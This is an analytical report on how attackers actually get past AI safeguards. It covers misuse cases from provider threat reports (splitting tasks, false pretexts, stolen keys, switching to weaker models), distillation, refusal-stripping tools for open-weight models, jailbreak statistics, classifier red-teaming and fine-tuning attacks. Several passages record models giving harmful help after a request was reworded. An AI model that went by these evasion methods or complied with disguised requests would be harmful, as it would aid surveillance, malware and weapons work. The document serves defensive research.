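Researchers chose the attacks in the previous section partly because others could repeat and score them, which real attackers have no reason to care about. In the cases Anthropic has published, people who misuse its API-served models give false reasons for their requests, split a job into harmless-looking pieces, hide behind other people's accounts, or switch to a model that refuses less. People who want an open-weight model without refusals can download one that someone has already altered.

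### The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, followed up a remark from people in industry that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses machine learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. The researchers went through these by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that were decades old.

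Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but someone running a criminal business may care more about time. Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in dollars.

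The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is stronger than their evidence, as they admitted on their conference poster. They wrote that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!" Other researchers still rely on this early work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, repeats the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients and cites Apruzzese for it.

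In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined how often outsiders have the access that researchers' attacks require. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both send inputs to their model and obtain the model itself, the access an attacker needs to compute its gradients directly. 34.6% reported that outsiders could send inputs to their model, whether or not they could also obtain it.

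The survey also found a mismatch between the number of queries that published attacks need and the number that respondents allow. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Fewer than 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that 8 of the 11 published attacks in the comparison needed.

Neither study provides much evidence about chatbots. People who send phishing pages or spam want a classifier to make a mistake, while someone who misuses a chatbot wants a useful answer. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they measured access rather than attacks. Their percentages also count one model per respondent. When a developer releases the weights of a popular model, everyone gets the access that very few of these respondents allowed, so whether any company releases weights matters more than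 what share of companies do.

### Accounts banned for hacking

Chatbot providers now publish their own records of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the paper covers only those with enough detail to classify. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

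Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 560 of them, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point scale of how worrying a case is, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

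An attacker's technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in that score. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, so an attacker could have the model do much of the work that used to require skill. A developer who plans only for experts would miss many of the people in this dataset who worried Anthropic most.

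This analysis is more useful for understanding attackers' goals than how they get past refusals. MITRE ATT&CK describes what hackers do to victims' networks, so it has no entry for rewording a request until a chatbot agrees. The totals also don't show how often Claude refused.

### Who misused Claude in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives more detail on methods. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. Nearly all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos.

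The people in these cases had very different resources. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, attacked government and military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Another included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. In Mali, someone who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which at least 25,000 people talked to within two weeks.

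### How they got help

Many of them disguised the purpose of their requests. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets hid what its software was for. The dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud. Refusal training can do little here, because a model that refused every request of this kind would also refuse honest companies that make such apps.

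Others split the work into requests that look harmless. One Iranian user was developing malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks spread over smaller sessions. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which seemed mundane by itself.

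Some users who were refused tried again with a different prompt. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user prompted it differently, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Other users got help without having to disguise their requests. Two Iranian surveillance units were refused when they asked for profiles of individuals or for propaganda, but they often got help when they asked for surveillance software.

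Attackers also put a lot of effort into getting and keeping access. They used false identities, private networks that hid their location, and resellers who pooled many customers behind one account. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes a provider uses to identify which customer to bill. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, which made them harder to spot.

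Some people came back after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service, which led to the discovery of an influence campaign in Kenya.

When one model refused, some attackers moved to another. The virology platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic considers the bird flu case a partial success, since the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. This seems right, but only if the models attackers can switch to are weaker.

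### Copying a model through its outputs

The largest operations in the report involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic objects to companies secretly distilling Claude on a huge scale, and attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese companies. OpenAI has complained of similar copying since early 2025, and Google published its own account of the problem in 2026.

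Anthropic gave totals for five of the companies. The periods differ, so the last column shows a rough daily average, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
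| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought records of conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a reselling service through a shell company. These figures and attributions come from an investigation by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names.

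Most of the requests probably looked harmless. The companies wanted answers to programming tasks and other problems that a model should help with, and three of them passed on questions from their own customers. Refusing harmful requests doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, because the harm comes from the number of answers and what the companies do with them.

The companies did have to get around one safeguard. Anthropic hides most of the reasoning Claude does before it answers, because that reasoning is so valuable for training. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A company that wants millions of answers has good reason to send that many prompts, and it doesn't need access to the model's gradients to do so.

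Z.ai wanted Claude's hacking skills in particular. It first tried Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its stronger safeguards, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff switched expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Copying can also put some of an API-served model's capabilities into weights that anyone can download, because several of these companies publish open-weight models. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers. In its own research, it found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about those subjects.

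### Open-weight models with the refusals removed

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. Abliterating a model means suppressing the internal activity that leads to a refusal. The program Heretic does this automatically.

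Hugging Face's rules forbid models meant for breaking into computers. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for "offensive cyber operations" (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). But other altered models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request.

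A tag does not show that anyone used a model for harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, agrees that unrestricted models help defenders investigate weaknesses but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits (何 quotes all three). Counting uploads can't settle this disagreement, because researchers and criminals can download the same file.

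*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), gives a more detailed count for January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for likely models and had GPT-5 sort the results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, and most of the copies came from people other than the original makers. The copies matter because compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer.

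### One person can tamper for everyone else

Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required knowing how its internals worked or how to retrain it. Heretic, a tool released that month, does it with a single command. In the 22 months before the release, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the following four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

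Other people then spread the uncensored models. One account, huihui-ai, made 192 of them, and others turned these into about 1,800 compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Hugging Face can delete one of these copies, but others will often remain under different accounts or on other sites such as Ollama.

Suppose 10,000 people want a sourdough recipe from a model that refuses to give one, and only one of them knows how to alter the weights. If the model is open-weight, that person can upload an altered copy for the other 9,999 to use. If the model is served through an API, the same person could publish a jailbreak, but the provider might notice and fix it for everyone. A developer who releases open weights may therefore badly underestimate the threat by considering only what the typical user can do, because everyone can benefit from the skill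 of the most capable person willing to share.

An incident in November 2026 suggests how fast these files spread. A researcher found five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face that would infect the computers of people who ran them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, had been uploaded only on 22 and 24 November, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama.

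Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one person may download a file several times and automated programs download files too. Five booby-trapped models are also weak evidence about the total for thousands of others. Still, two newly uploaded models drew hundreds of downloads a day, which suggests plenty of demand.

### Confirmed harm from models people run themselves

Much less is known about what people do with these models after downloading them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. These figures don't measure how many people ran the applications or who was harmed.

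Older evidence shows criminals selling access to such models. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, traced one service, FreedomGPT, to an uncensored version of Llama 2. Two others used Pygmalion-13B, which anyone could download. But the study found that Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two OpenAI models without public weights, were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages. Criminals who used open weights then gave up a good deal of quality, but they give up less in 2026 because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on AISI's hacking tests.

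Some of the best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, a provider of closed models. The consultant in Mali used Claude to write the surveillance system, but the system ran on local models inside the country. Anthropic's ban on the account ended the programming help but did not affect the finished system. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of these local models only because the same people were also using Claude, so its records would not include someone who did all the work on their own machine.

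### What the records leave out

Careful attackers are probably harder to detect, so published cases may overrepresent careless ones. Anthropic similarly regards an openly stated wish to cause harm with biology as a sign of an unsophisticated user. Some customers also have agreements that Anthropic will not keep their conversations, and the virology platform used one to hide its content.

When people run open-weight models locally, the developer has no logs to search for misuse. There may be few confirmed cases only because this misuse is harder to detect, so the low count can't show that open-weight models are misused less often than API-served ones.

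The records also describe how attackers behaved when easier methods still worked. Someone who can get help by calling malware a web development project doesn't need an automated search. If developers block the easy methods, attackers may give up or turn to harder ones. Z.ai's switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 and the 12,000 test requests are examples of two different responses. Past cases are therefore probably a better guide to the first attacks on a new safeguard than to later ones.

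### What the records show about gradients

In these cases, Anthropic describes people getting around Claude's refusals with methods a person could think of and type, or test by trial and error. This is some evidence that few users of API-served models compute gradients to find prompts, though its strength depends on whether a provider would notice if they did.

Suppose each attacker who uses gradients has a one in ten chance of leaving a trace that the provider recognises and reports. The chance of hearing about none of 50 such attackers would then be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With only five attackers, it would be 59%. If the chance of recognising and reporting each attacker were one in a hundred, the chance of hearing about none of 50 would be 61%. So the lack of reported cases is evidence against widespread use only if gradient attacks are fairly easy to recognise.

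A suffix of strange tokens from the GCG attack would stand out in a log. But other prompts made with an open-weight model can read like ordinary language, and the provider would see only the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search as GCG without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. So even an input that clearly came from an automated search may not reveal whether the attacker computed gradients.

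10a Labs found people using fine-tuning, which requires gradients, to remove refusals from open-weight models. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is therefore wrong for these models if taken literally, though many of these people may not think of themselves as attackers. Fewer of them now need gradients, because Heretic, which accounted for 54% of new uncensored models in early 2026, edits the model's internals without them. People who download the modified models don't have to do any of this computation themselves.

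## What should training assume when attackers can only send queries?

A developer that keeps its weights private should assume an attacker who can write any text, try thousands of times, learn from each refusal and prepare on other models first. Training can make each attempt less likely to work, but it can't limit the number of attempts, so the provider needs filters, monitoring and bans for that. The argument for training an API-served model as if attackers already had its weights is mostly weak unless the developer expects to release them.

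### What limits a query attacker

Queries cost money, a provider can cap how many each customer sends per minute, and an attacker who gets caught may lose the account. These limits matter less when an attack works with few tokens. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On Llama-3-8B, a method that puts the request into a fixed template used about 900 tokens per request, while one that refines its prompt through a long automated search used about 444,000, roughly 500 times as many. Across the ten models, the template method succeeded on 55% of requests and the search method on 58%.

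Some of the newer models were much harder to jailbreak. The average success rate of the 13 methods was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% on o1-mini. But attackers don't pick methods at random, so the average understates what a determined attacker can do. The automated search succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a method that disguises the request as a different task succeeded on 79.5%.

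*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. An attacker with a few hundred dollars would probably start with Grok or Gemini.

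### Repeated attempts and the risk of a ban

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it was 1.4% for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.4%, the chance is 51% after 50 attempts and 94% after 200. If better training cuts *p* to 0.14%, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts to reach 94%, which a script can still make easily if nobody stops it.

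Now suppose the provider bans the account with probability *d* after each failed attempt. The attacker gets another try only if the attempt fails and the provider misses it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Adding up the chances of success on the first try, the second and so on gives

chance of success before a ban = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table uses this formula with *p* at 1.4% and lets the attacker keep trying until a ban.

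| Chance of a ban after each failure | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 73% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 24% |

When *p* is much smaller than *d*, the chance of success with one account is roughly *p*/*d*. Halving *p* through better training or doubling *d* through better monitoring therefore halves the attacker's chance. Without the risk of a ban, halving *p* only makes a patient attacker wait twice as long, so refusal training is much more useful to a provider that also bans attackers. The last column shows why providers should also make new accounts hard to get.

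Real attempts aren't independent. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, someone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly succeed, but only 1,179 people (26%) ever did. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must also matter, and people who find a working method can reuse it. Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger from a typical person and understates the danger from a skilled one.

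### How much refusals contribute

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates safeguards built into the model (filtering its training data and training it further) from those applied at deployment (monitoring and access control). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of training, blocking and monitoring.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much each layer of defense helped. They sampled prompts from people who had tried to get a Claude model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ran those prompts against several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier that screened the prompts cut this to 2%, and adding another that screened the answers cut it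 to 0.5%.

Refusal training produced only a small drop, from 16% to 14%, in a test where it was hard to do well. The people who wrote the prompts were trying to get past classifiers as well as refusals, and they often changed a question so much that even the model without safety training gave an answer that didn't count. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well refusal training works against someone who asks plainly and gives up after a refusal.

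Xu and colleagues also compared defences inside and outside the weights, on a Mistral model and a Llama model. Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads the model's internal activity before it answers, cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model itself, was less consistent, with cuts of 23% to 100%. But the filter was much weaker against ActorBreaker, an attack that works towards the harmful request over several turns. On Mistral, the filter cut that attack's success by 32% and CircuitBreaker cut it by 63%. On Llama, the filter did better, with a cut of 46% compared with 24% for CircuitBreaker. A provider that uses both defences can cover some of the gaps in each, and should test them against long conversations as well as single prompts.

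### Testing the first Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested are language models trained to recognise harmful text. Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. For the sourdough model, it might allow questions about the history of bread and block instructions for making a starter. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the developer adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. One classifier checks each prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

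Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack (red-team) a prototype and estimated that 183 participated actively. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Participants had ten questions and knew how the system was built. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give.

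The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

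This is good evidence that classifiers can withstand skilled people, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic (a later section covers such drawbacks). In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5%. Those tests included some new kinds of jailbreak, but no people who could study the defence and adapt.

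Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model based on their most successful participant, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the attacker can't keep retrying a step, which would raise the chance of success. Retrying may help beginners less, because they often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and so may not know when to stop.

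### The 2026 successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could get past the first classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent text, and past the second by having the model disguise its answer. These attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive flawed instructions.

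The new design evaluates each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguises easier to spot. The version that uses the least compute starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computed while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also evaluates the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system blocks the answer if it is too high.

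Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems, using eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
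| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None by paid testers; some by outside experts |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The system seems very strong, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it above the others with confidence. If its true vulnerability rate matched that of the two classifiers in sequence, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. At the earlier design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%.

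The outside experts worked separately from the bounty programme and broke the third system with a lot of effort and automated tools. An attacker with similar skills and enough time may also break the fourth.

### Monitoring, records and identity

Monitoring can catch some attacks that the filters miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff asked Claude, after each of its answers, to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request, name the kind of harm, and give a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

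Those figures compare one automated judge with another, so the true detection rate could be lower. Even if they're accurate, they don't justify banning someone after one flag. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the monitor would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag about 10,000, or roughly 128 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches.

Repeated flags are much more informative than a single one. Someone who has 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags, while someone who has 20 harmless ones would get 0.2 on average. A virologist doing honest work might still get flagged repeatedly, so a person should review the account before banning it. The provider also has to keep some record of past conversations or flags, which can conflict with agreements not to keep customers' data.

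This kind of counting is probably the best defense against automated attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter, but triggered many flags along the way.

A ban works only if the person can't easily come back. As the misuse cases showed, attackers use false identities, resellers and stolen keys, and providers often know little about their customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time when the US government restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so it suspended both models for everyone.

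Better identity checks would also let a provider refuse less. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic is blocking penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

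A success rate can count a minor slip the same as a complete failure. The government imposed its restrictions after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

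Anthropic then published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on many kinds of attack |
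| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is already public |

The sum of the scores sets the level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level when they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

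The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available to the attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain in December 2021, before anyone had a tool that could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious once an open-weight model can do the same work without a jailbreak.

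This seems a better guide for training than a success rate alone. A developer can concentrate on broad jailbreaks that would help experts, and put less effort into ones that reveal only what a search engine would. But the score depends on who grades the jailbreak. In June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including hacking and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find and set their own timetable for fixing it.

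A shared scale might settle some of these arguments. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

### Attacks prepared on an open-weight model

An attacker can use gradients to find prompts that work on an open-weight model, then try them on an API-served one.

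Xu and colleagues created attacks on four models and tried them on three others. The automated search transferred best, succeeding 43% of the time, less than half its rate on the models it was designed for. Two methods that use persuasion or disguise the request as another task came next, at 36% and 32%, and neither requires gradients. Some attacks worked better on the new model, probably because it had weaker safety training. All three target models were open-weight, so the results are weak evidence about an API-served model with filters around it.

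The main danger of transfer is that attackers can test prompts in private, where failures can't get them banned. In the earlier example, attackers who faced a 10% risk of a ban after each failure had a 12% chance of success. If they first find a prompt that works 30% of the time on the target model, their chance rises to 81%.

Attacks that transfer from open-weight models never touch the API-served model's weights, so better security for those weights wouldn't prevent them. These attacks arrive as text, so the developer doesn't need to make refusals survive retraining by the attacker. The developer can use gradients on open-weight models to find prompts that transfer, and add them to its training data. It should also keep its filters private, because an attacker without a filter's weights can't compute its gradients and has to learn how it behaves by sending queries, which a monitor may notice.

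### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of an API-served model can do anything with them that someone who downloads open weights can. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, though a careful thief would try to keep one secret, and they took the risk from the most capable states seriously.

Even a high risk of theft would justify training against it only if the training could stop the thief. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state steals a model, and a 5% chance that tamper-resistant training would then stop the state from removing the model's refusals. The training would make a difference in 0.5% of cases. Security that cut the risk of theft from 10% to 5% would make a difference in 5% of cases, ten times as many, and would also protect the model's other capabilities.

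These numbers are invented, but a state that can steal closely guarded weights can probably also afford to retrain them. After a public leak, tamper resistance would hinder less capable people, but only until one skilled person removed the refusals and shared the result. The money for tamper resistance would do more good if spent on security, at least until someone shows that refusals can survive determined retraining.

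### Models that the developer will release later

The case for assuming weight access is much stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro only against query attackers, for example, would have prepared it only for the two weeks it was served through an API, before its weights were released. Better security can't keep attackers from getting weights that the developer intends to publish.

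More training just before the weights are released might work for refusals, if they can be made to last. It is a poor plan for dangerous knowledge, because the surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the data before training begins. A developer that decides on open weights only after training may have to start again, try to erase the knowledge, or keep the model closed.

If a developer has no plans to release a model's weights, the possibility that it might change its mind is a weak reason to train for a release now. It can decide later, and by then attackers may have other open-weight models that are just as good, since AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in hacking. A release several years from now would probably add little to what attackers can already do, though the developer should check this before releasing anything.

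## What changes when customers can fine-tune a hosted model?

A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model can remove most of its refusals by training it on a small file of examples, without having access to the weights. Researchers have not shown that refusals can reliably survive such training. A provider should therefore assume that a determined customer can remove them, and offer fine-tuning only where its other safeguards would be enough without them.

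### How a fine-tuning service works

The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains the model on it and hosts the result. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* suggests at least 100 to 500 examples. Customers can also set a few options, such as how many times the training goes through the file.

The provider can check the customer's data before training and the model afterward. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes these checks. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything too severe. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

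These categories don't explicitly include hacking or fraud, which were common in Anthropic's published misuse cases, so a model might pass both checks and still write malware when asked. Microsoft also doesn't charge customers for a rejection and tells them which categories caused it. This is fair to honest customers, but it lets an attacker learn about the filter without paying, unless Microsoft acts on repeated failures.

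Once the model is running, the provider can still filter its answers, monitor the account and delete the model.

### More than queries, less than the weights

A customer who can fine-tune the model may only have to remove its refusals once, instead of getting past them again for each new request as someone with only query access must.

The customer usually controls only the data. In a 2023 study of OpenAI's service, customers could change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. They couldn't compute gradients, choose a different loss, edit the model's internals or download the fine-tuned model. Services such as Tinker, which let customers write their own loss function, give an attacker much more control.

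### Ten examples for twenty cents

In that study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that got a 5, the most harmful grade.

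| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The "before" figures vary because each dataset used its own system prompt. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama-2 took only five weight updates. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the refusals. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

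The last two rows may matter more to an ordinary provider. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of harmless tasks, and a customer who trained on them would have no reason to expect a less safe model. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly erases the model's safety training, or that training the model to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that purely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

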